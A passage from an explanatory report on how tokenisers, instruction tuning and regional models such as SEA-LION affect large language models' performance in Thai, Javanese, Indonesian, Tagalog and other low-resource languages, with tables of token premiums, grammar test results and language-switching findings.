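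In ที่นี่, the consonants ท and น are letters, and each has a vowel mark and a tone mark above it. The old pattern cuts the word into four chunks: ท, its two marks, น, and its two marks. The table shows one possible order of merges, starting from the word's 18 bytes.

| Merge | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Join the first two bytes of both consonants and both vowel marks, which are identical | 14 |
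| Complete both vowel marks | 12 |
| Complete both tone marks, in two merges | 8 |
| Join each vowel mark to its tone mark | 6 |
| Complete ท and น, in two merges | 4 |
| Join ท to its marks, giving ที่ | 3 |
| Join น to its marks, giving นี่ | 2 |
| Join the two halves, giving ที่นี่ | 1 |

A tokeniser with the old pattern can't get below four tokens, however much Thai text is in its training sample, because the last three merges would cross chunk boundaries. A pattern that counts marks as part of a word allows all the merges, so the whole word can become one token.

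Regmi and colleagues published a study of this defect in August 2026. They trained pairs of tokenisers that differed only in whether the pattern accepted marks as part of a word. In Nepali, which also writes many vowels as marks, fertility was 4.78 with the defect and 1.58 without it. They then varied the share of Nepali in the training sample from 5% to 95%. Fertility changed by 34% in the tokeniser that accepted marks, but by less than 2% in the defective one. A developer who saw Nepali words in fragments might therefore waste a lot of effort collecting more Nepali text.

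Regmi and colleagues counted chunks for Thai but did not train Thai tokenisers. The old pattern cuts 100 characters of Thai into 37.4 chunks on average, compared with 4.1 when marks count as part of a word. The ratio of 9 is the highest among the 26 languages they examined. The defect clearly makes Thai tokenisation worse, but by far less than nine times. Thai has no spaces between words, so the corrected pattern leaves chunks of about 24 characters, often whole phrases, and few phrases are common enough to become single tokens. Arimbur and colleagues deliberately cut Thai into chunks of at most six letters with their marks.

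The defect is still common in open-weight models. Regmi and colleagues checked 1,345 of the most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found it in 63% of them. It does no harm in a model that people use only for English. In October 2026, Chaudhary examined 24 tokenisers and found the defect in those of Llama 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and GLM-5.3. The tokenisers of GPT-4o, Llama 4, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4 keep marks with their letters, and Gemma 4's has no such pattern.

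### Premiums in recent tokenisers

Studies from 2023 found that the same text could take more than 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Some of those figures are now badly out of date. For Nepali, the ratio fell from 4.76 with GPT-4's tokeniser to 1.61 with GPT-4o's.

The next table shows premiums that Chaudhary measured for two widely used open-weight model families, and the share of each language's characters that are marks.

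| Language | Marks | Llama 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 21% | 2.19 | 2.55 |
| Burmese | 50% | 11.62 | 8.93 |
| Hindi | 31% | 2.52 | 4.42 |
| Amharic | none | 7.59 | 4.05 |
| Korean | none | 1.49 | 1.63 |

Thai text takes relatively few Llama 3 tokens, and the same content in Burmese takes more than five times as many. The vowel-sign defect isn't the only cause of high token counts. Amharic also has a high count, but the defect can't affect it because its script has no separate vowel signs. The Llama 3 tokeniser's vocabulary presumably contains very few Amharic words.

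Llama 3's Thai premium also has two causes. The original tokeniser had too few Thai tokens, and the defect limited how much adding more could lower the premium. When Chaudhary added about 32,000 Thai tokens, the premium fell to 1.49 with the defect still in place and to 0.95 with the pattern corrected. Correcting the pattern without adding tokens barely helps. In Nepali, it left Llama 3's premium at about 2.6, because the old merges still produced the same pieces. DeepSeek's tokeniser doesn't have this defect, but its Nepali premium is even higher, at 2.97.

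*Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) compared GPT-4o's tokeniser with those of two open-weight models. It used 120 short texts that help beginners fix Python errors, translated from English into five languages.

| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
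| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

GPT-4o's tokeniser had the lowest premium in every language. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer to avoid paying for a closed one may need about three times as many tokens for Bengali. The Bengali premium of 1.56 is probably lower than it would be for ordinary text, because the translations kept programming terms in English. It was 1.79 in the longer texts that were mostly in Bengali script. The extra cost is small for short questions. Roy and colleagues calculated that, at GPT-4o's price in May 2026, a thousand Bengali requests cost 7 cents more than a thousand English ones, not counting the answers.

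The audit covers only two open-weight models, both old, so it doesn't show that open-weight models always have worse tokenisers. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, uses the same tokeniser as GPT-4o, and Chaudhary found that Gemma 4 had a slightly lower premium for Nepali than either. The Nepali premium fell from 4.42 in Qwen3 to 2.20 in Qwen3.5.

None of these studies reports a premium for Indonesian, Javanese or Tagalog. Arimbur and colleagues counted tokens in 204 languages but give separate figures for only 34, none of them from Southeast Asia. The gap is strange, because FLORES-200 includes all three languages and many tokenisers are public, so anyone could count the tokens in a few minutes. Indonesian probably has the lowest premium of the three, since tokenisers are usually trained on much more Indonesian text than Javanese or Tagalog.

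### Does a high premium make a model worse?

Lundin and colleagues tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. For each of the 10 models with public tokenisers, they regressed accuracy on fertility (tokens per word) separately in five school and general-knowledge subjects. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 regressions. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. In the steepest case, Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, each additional token per word was associated with an 18.5 percentage point drop in accuracy.

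Fifty negative slopes are weaker evidence than they seem, because every regression uses the same few languages. A language with little text online is likely to have high fertility in every tokeniser, and every model is likely to handle it badly. The slopes would then be negative even if tokenisation had no effect on accuracy. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. Their published statistics are also consistent with 17 data points per regression, one more than the number of African languages. If the extra one is English, its low fertility and high scores probably make the slopes steeper.

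The gap between languages can narrow a good deal without a new tokeniser. DeepSeek's developers made R1 by further training the base model of DeepSeek V3, and the two models use the same tokeniser. In the study, V3 scored 34 points lower in the African languages than in English, and R1 scored 23 points lower. Both models split the questions into the same number of pieces, so differences in training must explain the improvement.

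Shani and colleagues reviewed research on why models do worse in some languages and concluded that the gaps often shrink when researchers equalise how finely tokenisers split the text, how many bytes the text takes, and how much of it the models see in training. For example, languages with many word endings used to look especially hard for models, but the effect is much weaker in studies that control for tokenisation or the amount of text. This is good evidence against the idea that some languages are inherently too difficult for models. It doesn't show how much tokenisation matters by itself, because a fixed number of training tokens also contains less text in a language that needs more tokens for the same content.

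The better test is to train models that differ only in their tokenisers. Regmi and colleagues did this with three small models of 268 million parameters, trained on Nepali and English. They scored how well each model predicted new Nepali text, using bits per byte, where lower is better. Unlike a score per token, this measure allows a fair comparison between tokenisers.

| Tokeniser | Training tokens | Bits per byte in Nepali |
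|---|---|---|
| With the vowel-sign defect | 4.00 billion | 0.4080 |
| Without the defect | 4.00 billion | 0.3899 |
| With the defect, but given as much text as the model without it | 6.36 billion | 0.3925 |

With the same number of tokens, the model without the defect did 4.4% better. Most of this advantage disappeared when the defective model was trained on the same amount of text, which took 59% more computing power. The remaining 0.65% difference could be chance, because Regmi and colleagues trained each model only once. In this experiment, then, the defect hurt performance mainly by reducing how much Nepali text the model could be trained on with a fixed amount of computing power.

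In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) ran a much broader experiment, training models of 1.27 billion parameters that were identical except for their tokenisers, which had 46 different set-ups. The main comparison covered 31 languages, including Thai. Within a language, models whose tokenisers had higher fertility predicted text worse. A rise of one standard deviation in fertility added 0.018 bits per byte, or about 1.5%, to the prediction error. But in a test covering 24 languages, fertility was not significantly related to how often a model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. This test comes closer to measuring fluency, though preferring a correct sentence is easier than writing one.

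Making token counts more equal across languages doesn't reliably produce a better model. In Meister's experiment, the model whose tokeniser had the most equal token counts was one of the worst at predicting text among models with similar tokenisers. This may be because the tokeniser had many tokens for languages that were rare in the training data, so each of those tokens appeared too few times for the model to learn it well.

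Chaudhary also changed the tokenisers of two existing models and trained them further on Nepali and English. The versions that kept their original tokenisers predicted Nepali best, although they split it into at least two and a half times as many tokens as the versions with the corrected pattern and new Nepali tokens did. Each model had only a gigabyte of Nepali to learn the new tokens from, so more training might have changed the outcome.

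A 2021 experiment that Meister reviews found larger effects. Replacing a multilingual tokeniser with one made for a single language improved results on nearly all tasks, and the choice of tokeniser mattered about as much as the language's share of the training text. It's therefore too early to dismiss tokenisation as a cause of poor quality. But all the recent experiments used small models, and none asked native speakers to rate the writing.

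A language can also have a high premium even when the tokeniser has plenty of its text. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenisers, each on one of 97 languages, and controlled for the amount and content of the text and the size of the vocabulary. Token counts still varied widely between languages. The paper found that the rules for splitting text before merging affect the premium, and that each language has its own best vocabulary size.

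### What this means for the four languages

Indonesian, Javanese and Tagalog are all usually written in Latin letters, so script can't explain why Javanese falls so far below Indonesian. Ordinary letters take one byte in all three languages, and Regmi and colleagues found that the vowel-sign defect does not affect languages written in Latin script.

Javanese words could still take more tokens than Indonesian ones. Yoruba, which is also written in Latin letters, had the highest premium of the five languages with GPT-4o's tokeniser, although its many accents and dots probably contributed. A formal Javanese word such as *ajangipun* is likely to be rare in any tokeniser's training sample and to be split into several tokens. But this would largely be another effect of scarce Javanese text, and adding Javanese tokens to the vocabulary wouldn't give the model more Javanese to learn from.

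Models with the same tokeniser can also differ greatly in how fluently they write Javanese. The larger of the two Llama 3.1 models wrote much more fluently than the smaller one, although its task was easier. A high token count doesn't prevent good results either. In the dialogue games, GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English, although Maltese words typically take about twice as many tokens.

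Thai is the only one of the four with a clear disadvantage from its script. Its speakers pay more than twice as much as English speakers to process the same content with Llama 3's tokeniser, partly because of the vowel-sign defect. The effect on quality seems smaller. GPT-4o mini, whose tokeniser doesn't have the defect, scored only 0.17 higher than Llama 3.1 8B for fluency in Thai, and that difference could also come from the model's size or training. To measure the effect directly, someone would have to repeat the Nepali experiment in Thai and have native speakers grade the results.

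## What does instruction tuning do to weaker languages?

Tokenisers and pretraining text shape the base model, but almost everyone chats with a version that developers have tuned. Most of the examples and preferences used for tuning are in English and a few other large languages. Tuning makes the model far more useful in all its languages, but it can also make the model's grammar less accurate and lead it to answer in the wrong language, especially for languages with little text.

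### How English examples affect other languages

A model's languages share most of its parameters, so training on an English question and answer also changes how it writes Javanese. This can help. A base model may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing a list, but if it learns from English examples to answer instead, it will usually do so in Javanese too. Training can also make its Javanese worse. It may slightly lower the probability of a correct Javanese word ending, and the tuning data may contain no Javanese text to raise it again. Preference training has the same problem when people compare only English answers, because they never choose a grammatical Javanese sentence over an ungrammatical one.

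Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) found in *IndoSafety* that the benefit of safety tuning in Indonesian did carry over to Javanese. They tuned Sailor2, the Southeast Asian model, on 2,014 harmful requests in standard Indonesian, each paired with a safe answer. They tested it before and after tuning on 500 other requests in each of several languages, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Unsafe answers fell from 201 to 35 in formal Indonesian and from 196 to 45 in Javanese, although the tuning data contained no Javanese.

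*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training reduced the correctness and fluency of a model with 8 billion parameters, and that the drop was larger in low-resource languages. In those languages, training on a balanced mix of languages preserved correctness better than training on English alone, but fluency was about the same.

On tasks with answers that a program can check, adding languages to the tuning data usually helps. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, tuned five base models on arithmetic or on calling software functions, using 22 mixes of languages for each. Tuning in almost any language improved scores in all of them. Adding a second language to English raised accuracy in the added language by a median of 8 or 9 percentage points over English-only tuning. Languages outside the mix gained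 about 2 or 3 points, and English usually improved too. Each added language came with its own translated copy of the examples, so the bilingual models trained on twice as many examples, which may explain part of the gain. The scores also don't measure whether the models' grammar got worse, because a correct sum gets full marks even if the Bengali is clumsy.

### Grammar before and after tuning

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, October 2026) compared the grammar of base models and their tuned versions. It used MultiBLiMP, a test with 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages. Each pair is two sentences that differ in one word form, and only one is grammatical. All the pairs test whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject. For example, "The points system acts as a guide" is grammatical, and "The points system act as a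 guide" is not. In the main version of the test, a model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

The study covers six open-weight families: Gemma 3, Gemma 4, Llama 3, Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and TinyAya. Chen and Jumelet grouped the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table shows the average for the largest model in each family, followed by the results for Gemma 4 31B, which lost the most.

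| Web text in the language (tokens) | Languages | Six families: base / tuned | Gemma 4 31B: base / tuned | Share of Gemma's above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9 / 94.5 | 98.86 / 91.79 | 14% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 / 89.9 | 97.77 / 86.95 | 23% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 / 79.0 | 88.22 / 76.96 | 29% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3 / 62.5 | 68.61 / 61.08 | 40% |

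Chen and Jumelet call the drop in accuracy the linguistic alignment tax. For Gemma 4 31B, the drop is similar in the top and bottom groups, but it is a larger share of the base model's above-chance accuracy in the bottom group. In the top group, the base model scored 48.86 points above chance, and instruction tuning lowered that by 7.07 points, or 14%. In the bottom group, it scored 18.61 points above chance, and tuning lowered that by 7.53 points, or 40%.

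The 40% is probably too high. The bottom group includes languages in which base models do worse than chance, such as Tupinambá, which has only nine pairs. These languages lower the average, which makes any loss look proportionally larger. For Gemma 3 27B, the same calculation gives 30%. Chen and Jumelet calculated the loss for each language separately, left out 12 languages in which a base model scored no better than chance, and got 20.6%, still almost three times the 7.1% lost in the top group.

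The loss from tuning varies widely by model family. Averaged over all 101 languages, scores fell by about 1 point for Qwen 3.5, 1.7 for Llama 3, 2.1 for TinyAya, 2.2 for Qwen 3, 4.7 for Gemma 3 and 9.5 for Gemma 4. TinyAya, which its developers designed for small languages, reversed the usual pattern by losing more in the top group of languages (4.4 points) than in the bottom group (0.3). In four of the study's 23 pairs of base and tuned models, all of them Qwen, the tuned model scored higher. The developers have not published their tuning methods in enough detail to explain these differences.

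The averages also combine gains and losses. Gemma 4 31B got 14.5% of the pairs right before tuning and wrong afterwards, and 2.9% wrong before and right afterwards. The pairs it lost were mostly ones in which it had only slightly preferred the correct sentence. But weak preferences don't fully explain why small languages lose more pairs. Among pairs with equally strong preferences, the odds of losing one were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the bottom group than in the top group, depending on the family.

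### Could the chat format explain the drop?

A tuned model normally receives text inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. Chen and Jumelet scored the base models on plain sentences but put the same sentences inside the template for the tuned models. A lone sentence with no request is unusual in a chat, so some of the drop in scores could come from the format rather than a loss of grammar.

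Their other three methods help to judge this objection. In two, they introduced the sentence with a short line such as "The following is a sentence in German," written in English or in the language of the test. In the third, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was grammatical.

| Method | Gemma 4 31B base | Gemma 4 31B tuned | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence alone | 85.6 | 76.1 | 9.5 |
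| Probability after an English introduction | 88.1 | 79.8 | 8.4 |
| Probability after an introduction in the same language | 88.4 | 78.1 | 10.3 |
| Asking which sentence is grammatical | 84.4 | 82.3 | 2.1 |

When asked directly, the tuned model scored 6 points higher than it did when judged by its probabilities, and only 2 points below the base model. It had evidently kept more of its grammar knowledge than the main test showed. But a base model isn't trained to answer questions, so this method may underrate it and hide some of the loss. The template also can't be harmful in itself, since Qwen 3.5 was tested with one too and lost only a point.

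Testing the tuned models on plain sentences too would separate the two causes, but the study does not report this. Without those results, Gemma 4's 9.5-point drop is best treated as an upper estimate of the grammar it lost. The distinction matters less to users than it might seem, because an assistant always writes inside its template. The main test still differed from normal use, though, because it didn't include a request for the model to answer.

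### Does this apply to Southeast Asian languages?

The test includes no language native to Southeast Asia. It covers Gothic, Hittite and Skolt Sami, but not Indonesian, Javanese, Thai or Tagalog. The "Karo" on its list is not the Karo Batak of Sumatra. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), which introduced the test, acknowledges a strong bias towards Indo-European languages, partly because they tend to have more of this kind of agreement.

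The same test could not simply be translated. An Indonesian verb such as *makan* ("eat") stays the same whether the subject is "I", "she" or "they", and Thai verbs don't change with the subject either, so a model can't make this mistake in those languages. Javanese verbs change with the speech level, and Tagalog verbs change with aspect and with which noun is in focus, but neither language has English-style agreement. A model could still get worse at Indonesian prefixes, Thai classifiers or Tagalog verb forms, but the study provides no evidence either way.

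*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) looked for a comparable test in Indonesian and found none. The LINDSEA collection contains Indonesian minimal pairs, but some depend on meaning instead of grammar. (An invented example is *Buku itu membaca Ani*, which is grammatical but means "the book reads Ani.") LINDSEA's creators also tested models by asking them questions, not by comparing probabilities.

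Javanese speech levels would suit a new test, with pairs such as *aku mangan* ("I eat") and the incorrect *aku dhahar*. Running these pairs through the base and tuned versions of one model would show whether tuning makes it worse at telling them apart. In *SEADialogues*, native speakers graded only tuned models, so their scores can't show how much of Llama's bad Javanese was present before tuning.

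Judging by its amount of web text, Javanese would probably belong in the study's third group, with Welsh and Irish. In that group, tuning reduced Gemma 4 31B's above-chance accuracy by 29%, but Qwen 3.5's by only 4%. Someone choosing an open-weight model for Javanese should therefore compare the tuned versions directly, because a model that does well before tuning may not do well afterward.

### How researchers measure wrong-language responses

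A tuned model can also write good sentences in the wrong language. Marchisio and colleagues built the first benchmark for this problem in 2024. According to *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), it covers 15 languages and has two parts, one where the model should answer in the language of the request and one where an English request asks for an answer in another language. The benchmark includes Indonesian and Vietnamese but not Javanese, Thai or Tagalog.

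The benchmark's main measure is the line-level pass rate, the share of answers in which a program identifies every line as being in the right language. Other measures count words. *TLPO* (2026), for example, accepts a word if all its characters belong to the script of the requested language.

Word-level and line-level scores can differ widely. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 Thai answers, each with ten equally long lines, one of them in English. The word-level score is 90%, while the line-level pass rate is zero. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) points out that word-counting rules can't distinguish a real switch of language from a name, an abbreviation or a common loanword. A Thai answer would score lower for mentioning "iPhone".

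Leading models now rarely use the wrong script. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found Latin letters where there should be none in 0.35% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat and 1.06% from the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1. Qwen3-235B, another open-weight model, did worse, with misplaced Latin letters in 5.07% of its answers and misplaced Chinese or Japanese characters in 2.27%.

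These figures are mildly reassuring for Thai, which has its own script, but irrelevant to Javanese. If a chatbot answers a Javanese question entirely in Indonesian, a script-based measure gives the answer a perfect score because every letter is Latin. Identifying the language of each line should work better, but it has the same weakness as the filters for web text. *What Language is This?* (2026) notes that language identification programs do worse on closely related languages and on languages with little text. Sinanta and colleagues' dictionary check can detect some of the mixing, but it accepts any Indonesian word that Javanese also uses.

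### Why Indonesian may displace Javanese

*LoraxBench* includes a sentence about a victory over the Romans in both languages:

| Language | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Indonesian | *Setelah pertempuran melawan Romawi, Muawiyah dan tentaranya menang.* |
| Casual Javanese | *Sawise tarung nglawan wong-wong Romawi, Muawiyah karo prajurite iso menang.* |

Javanese and Indonesian share the names and the word *menang* ("win"), and their words for "against", *nglawan* and *melawan*, are nearly identical. Each token a model writes depends on the text so far. After *Romawi, Muawiyah*, the model could continue with Javanese *karo* or Indonesian *dan*, which both mean "and" here. Words shared by both languages do little to make Javanese more likely, and the model was trained on far more Indonesian. Once it writes *dan*, further Indonesian becomes even more likely. Javanese training text that mixes in Indonesian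 also makes switching more likely.

This explanation is an inference, but it fits both the results of Sinanta and colleagues' dictionary check and the mismatch between human and AI scores for Aya's Javanese.

Models do not always drift into Indonesian. Azmi and colleagues checked the language of answers from GPT-4o, Sailor2 and SahabatAI, an Indonesian model. Most answers to Javanese and Sundanese requests were in the language of the request. GPT-4o's answers to Minangkabau requests were split more evenly between Minangkabau and Indonesian. The requests in this study were in the local language, whereas *SEADialogues* used English instructions, which gave the models no Javanese sentences to continue from. The researchers used GPT-4o, one of the models tested, to identify the language of each answer, and it was right for 97 of the 100 answers they checked by hand.

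A model may also replace a weaker language with one that is not closely related to it. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026), a language identifier recognised only 63% of Gemini's texts and 53% of GPT-4o mini's as Fongbe, a language of Benin. It most often labelled the others English, Yoruba or French. For Hausa, which has many more speakers, the figures were 89% and 100%. Gemini's rate for Fongbe also depended on the task. It was 100% when the instructions set tight constraints but only 12% for dialogues.

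### What triggers the switch, and what prevents it

Instruction tuning can directly cause a model to answer in the wrong language. *CC-Tuning* (2025) found frequent wrong-language answers in a model whose tuning data often paired a question in one language with an answer in another. Developers create such pairs to transfer knowledge from large languages to small ones, but the model also learns that an answer need not be in the same language as the question.

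The language of the text given to a model can also affect the language of its answer. Many assistants search for documents and add them to the request, so a Thai customer's question may reach the model with three pages of English. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that documents in another language could cause the model to answer in a language other than the one requested. Asking for step-by-step reasoning could also make answers start in the right language and gradually turn into English. The drift often changed the language of an answer but not its content. As graded by GPT-4o, more than half of the answers in Arabic and Chinese, and often more than 60% in Russian, matched the facts of the reference answer, even when their wording scored badly.

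The best-supported fix is instruction tuning in more languages. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B often switched languages, usually to English. A version with multilingual tuning almost never did, and neither did Meta's next release, Llama 3.1 8B. However, the benchmark covers only 15 languages, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote very poor Javanese in *SEADialogues*.

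Other methods work on single tokens. *Language Confusion Gate* and *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) try to make tokens from the wrong language less likely as the model generates text. *TLPO* uses further training for the same purpose. All three measure success at least partly by script, so their results provide little evidence about keeping Indonesian out of Javanese, since both are usually written in the Latin alphabet.

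Users can also include more of the language in their requests. Sinanta and colleagues compared plain requests with requests that included example texts by a native speaker and requests that added 300 dictionary words. The first figure in each cell is the share of words missing from the dictionary, and the second is native speakers' fluency rating for paragraphs, out of 5.

| Language | Plain request | With examples | With examples and words |
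|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 25% / 4.39 | 20% / 4.23 | 9% / 3.81 |
| Minangkabau | 37% / 3.42 | 22% / 3.58 | 6% / 3.92 |
| Acehnese | 41% / 2.63 | 32% / 2.74 | 6% / 3.44 |
| Hitu | 84% / 1.61 | 61% / 2.12 | 6% / 2.83 |

The sharp fall in missing words in the last column is partly a result of the test's design, because the supplied words came from the same dictionary that the researchers used for scoring. The fluency ratings, which are better evidence, improved in the three languages that the models wrote worst. They fell in Javanese, probably in part because the dictionary and the annotator used different dialects. So a word list is worth trying in Acehnese, but it may do more harm than good in a language that a model already writes fairly well.

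### Thinking in English, answering in Thai

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning may be in a different language from the answer. *HealMed* (2026) examined 15 responses per language from HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model. Seven of the Thai responses included visible reasoning, and in all seven it was mainly in English. The same was true of only two of the nine Japanese responses with visible reasoning.

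Tuning that rewards correct answers can teach a model to reason in English without being asked to. The model makes several attempts at a maths problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. If attempts that switch to English succeed more often, the model learns to switch. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained three small models this way on school maths problems translated into Thai.

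| Model | Correct answers: before / after | Thai words in the output: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.5% / 29.7% | 81.7% / 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.6% / 68.3% | 87.2% / 8.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.3% / 74.6% | 94.2% / 84.1% |

Two of the models got much better at the problems and almost stopped using Thai. Llama kept most of its Thai, but when the researchers trained it on Ukrainian problems, the share of its words that were in Ukrainian fell from 83% to 0.3%. Harder problems made switching languages more likely. Qwen2.5 kept to Korean on the school problems but switched to English when the researchers added harder ones.

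Two changes to training prevented most of the switching, but both made the gain in accuracy smaller. With less random sampling during training, 82% of Llama's words stayed in Ukrainian, but it solved 64% of the problems instead of 71%. The other change was to reward the model for using Ukrainian. These models are very small by current standards, but the paper reports the same trade-off in larger ones.

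Whether English reasoning is a fault depends on what the user needs. For a Thai pupil who wants only the answer to a sum, it may be the better choice. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), which compared English with nine other languages, found that larger models did better when they reasoned in English than in the user's language, especially on long maths problems. But a pupil who also wants to follow the steps can't do so if she doesn't read English. Asking for Thai reasoning may not help, since models often ignore such instructions, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). The paper also tried starting the reasoning with a short sentence in the desired language for the model to continue. *x1* (2026) trains a model to reason in whichever language the developer specifies and still answer in the user's.

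Reasoning in English also adds a translation step. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reasoned better in English, but sometimes mistranslated the question and made errors they would probably have avoided in the original language. Javanese could be especially vulnerable, because English "you" and "eat" don't preserve the speech level, and the model would have to restore it in the answer. None of these studies tested that. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models to do most of their reasoning in English but keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean. These models outperformed models that reasoned in only one of the two languages. A Javanese version could keep the forms of address in Javanese.

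Reasoning before writing can also help a model stay in a small language. Sinanta and colleagues tested their three models with and without reasoning in Minangkabau, Acehnese and Hitu. With reasoning, the share of words missing from the dictionary fell from 29% to 23% for Gemini and from 35% to 32% for GPT, but rose from 38% to 39% for Claude.

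## Do regional models and other remedies close the gap?

Several remedies narrow the gap, mostly in languages where the starting model was weakest. SEA-LION is AI Singapore's family of regional models. The larger model in its latest release scores more than twice as high in Tamil as the general model it was built from, but only 2 points higher in Indonesian. Much of the quality of regional models also comes from the general models that developers use to build and teach them.

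### How SEA-LION version 3 was made

The usual remedy for scarce text is continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on text in chosen languages. Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that this works better than training from scratch for any language with as little text as Indonesian. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe in *SEA-LION* how they did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

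They first ran small trials on 10 billion tokens each to compare data mixes. They settled on 55% text in Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code, and trained each model on 200 billion tokens. They included the English and code to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills as training adjusts a model's parameters to new data. The web text they collected for the region covered ten languages, including Indonesian, Thai and Filipino but not Javanese.

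Ng and colleagues next instruction-tuned their models in two rounds. The first used about 9.5 million examples, mostly English questions on maths, code and reasoning. The second used about 7.3 million. Two general models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 32B, generated 5 million of these in Southeast Asian languages. The team then trained its own models on preferences between answers.

Between these stages they merged models, which takes no further training. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the original model. Tuning one copy on Southeast Asian examples raises it to 0.56, and chat tuning lowers it to 0.47 in another copy. Adding both changes (+0.06 and −0.03) to the original gives 0.53. Doing this for billions of parameters can keep much of what both copies learned, as long as they started from the same model.

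The table shows the Llama version's scores at every stage. The first column of scores gives the average across several language tasks in Thai, such as translation and answering questions about a passage.

| Stage | Thai tasks | Thai chat | Following English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as tuned by Meta | 45.3 | 54.3 | 77.0 |
| Continued pretraining | 42.8 | not tested | 16.6 |
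| English tuning | 46.2 | 46.5 | 62.9 |
| Southeast Asian tuning | 50.9 | 47.0 | 78.8 |
| First merge | 51.7 | 50.3 | 76.2 |
| Merge with other Llama assistants | 51.9 | 58.9 | 82.6 |
| Preference training | 46.8 | 64.9 | 75.8 |
| Final merge | 55.9 | 65.1 | 80.4 |

Continued pretraining nearly destroyed the model's ability to follow English instructions, although a quarter of the training text was English. The model had gone back to predicting text and needed tuning again before it was useful as an assistant. Preference training improved its Thai chat but made it worse at the other Thai tasks. The final merge then made it better at those tasks than it had been before preference training.

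The finished models kept their English ability overall. On six English tests, the average rose from 27.9 to 30.4 for Llama and from 28.9 to 35.4 for Gemma. More than half of Gemma's gain came from one maths test on which Google's tuned model had scored 0.2. The untuned Gemma scored 13.1 on it, so the tuned one was probably putting its answers in the wrong format. But continued pretraining alone lowered the base Gemma model's English scores by 3.3 points in maths and 1.7 on a test of knowledge.

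The gains in Southeast Asian languages depended heavily on the starting model:

| Test | Llama: before / after | Gemma: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian tasks | 51.5 / 60.5 | 64.0 / 66.3 |
| Thai tasks | 45.3 / 55.9 | 57.2 / 59.2 |
| Vietnamese tasks | 51.3 / 61.5 | 59.9 / 64.9 |
| Tamil tasks | 15.4 / 43.6 | 52.3 / 58.8 |
| Indonesian chat | 56.4 / 62.7 | 68.8 / 65.9 |
| Thai chat | 54.3 / 65.1 | 73.5 / 69.1 |
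| Vietnamese chat | 57.6 / 68.3 | 68.4 / 73.3 |

Llama improved on everything. Gemma, which was much better to begin with, gained about 2 points on the Indonesian and Thai tasks but got worse at chatting in both languages. Even after this training, Llama scored below the ordinary Gemma on the Indonesian and Thai tasks.

The paper's headline averages make the improvement look larger. Gemma's average rises by 14 points, from 55.3 to 69.4, but no individual score in the same table rises by more than 10.5. An average can't rise by more than the largest rise among its component scores, so Ng and colleagues presumably calculated the two averages differently.

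### SEA-LION in 2026

AI Singapore has since changed both its starting models and its methods. For the May 2026 version, it skipped continued pretraining and only tuned and merged Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. The newest release, described in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), dates from September and builds on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models. One version has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token, and the other has 120 billion, of which 12 billion are active.

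This time, continued pretraining used mainly questions and answers, worked reasoning, code, and sentences paired with their English translations, instead of ordinary web pages. Javanese appeared only in the translation pairs, with an eighth of the weight of Indonesian or Thai. Filipino was missing from this data, though the developers included it in the tuning data.

Most of the tuning used on-policy distillation. The model being trained, the student, writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, gives probabilities for each token in it. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This corrects mistakes the student actually makes, which copying finished answers might not do. The teacher was Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters.

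| Language | 30B: before / after | 120B: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 / 10.6 | 5.0 / 31.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 / 61.8 | 66.9 / 71.0 |
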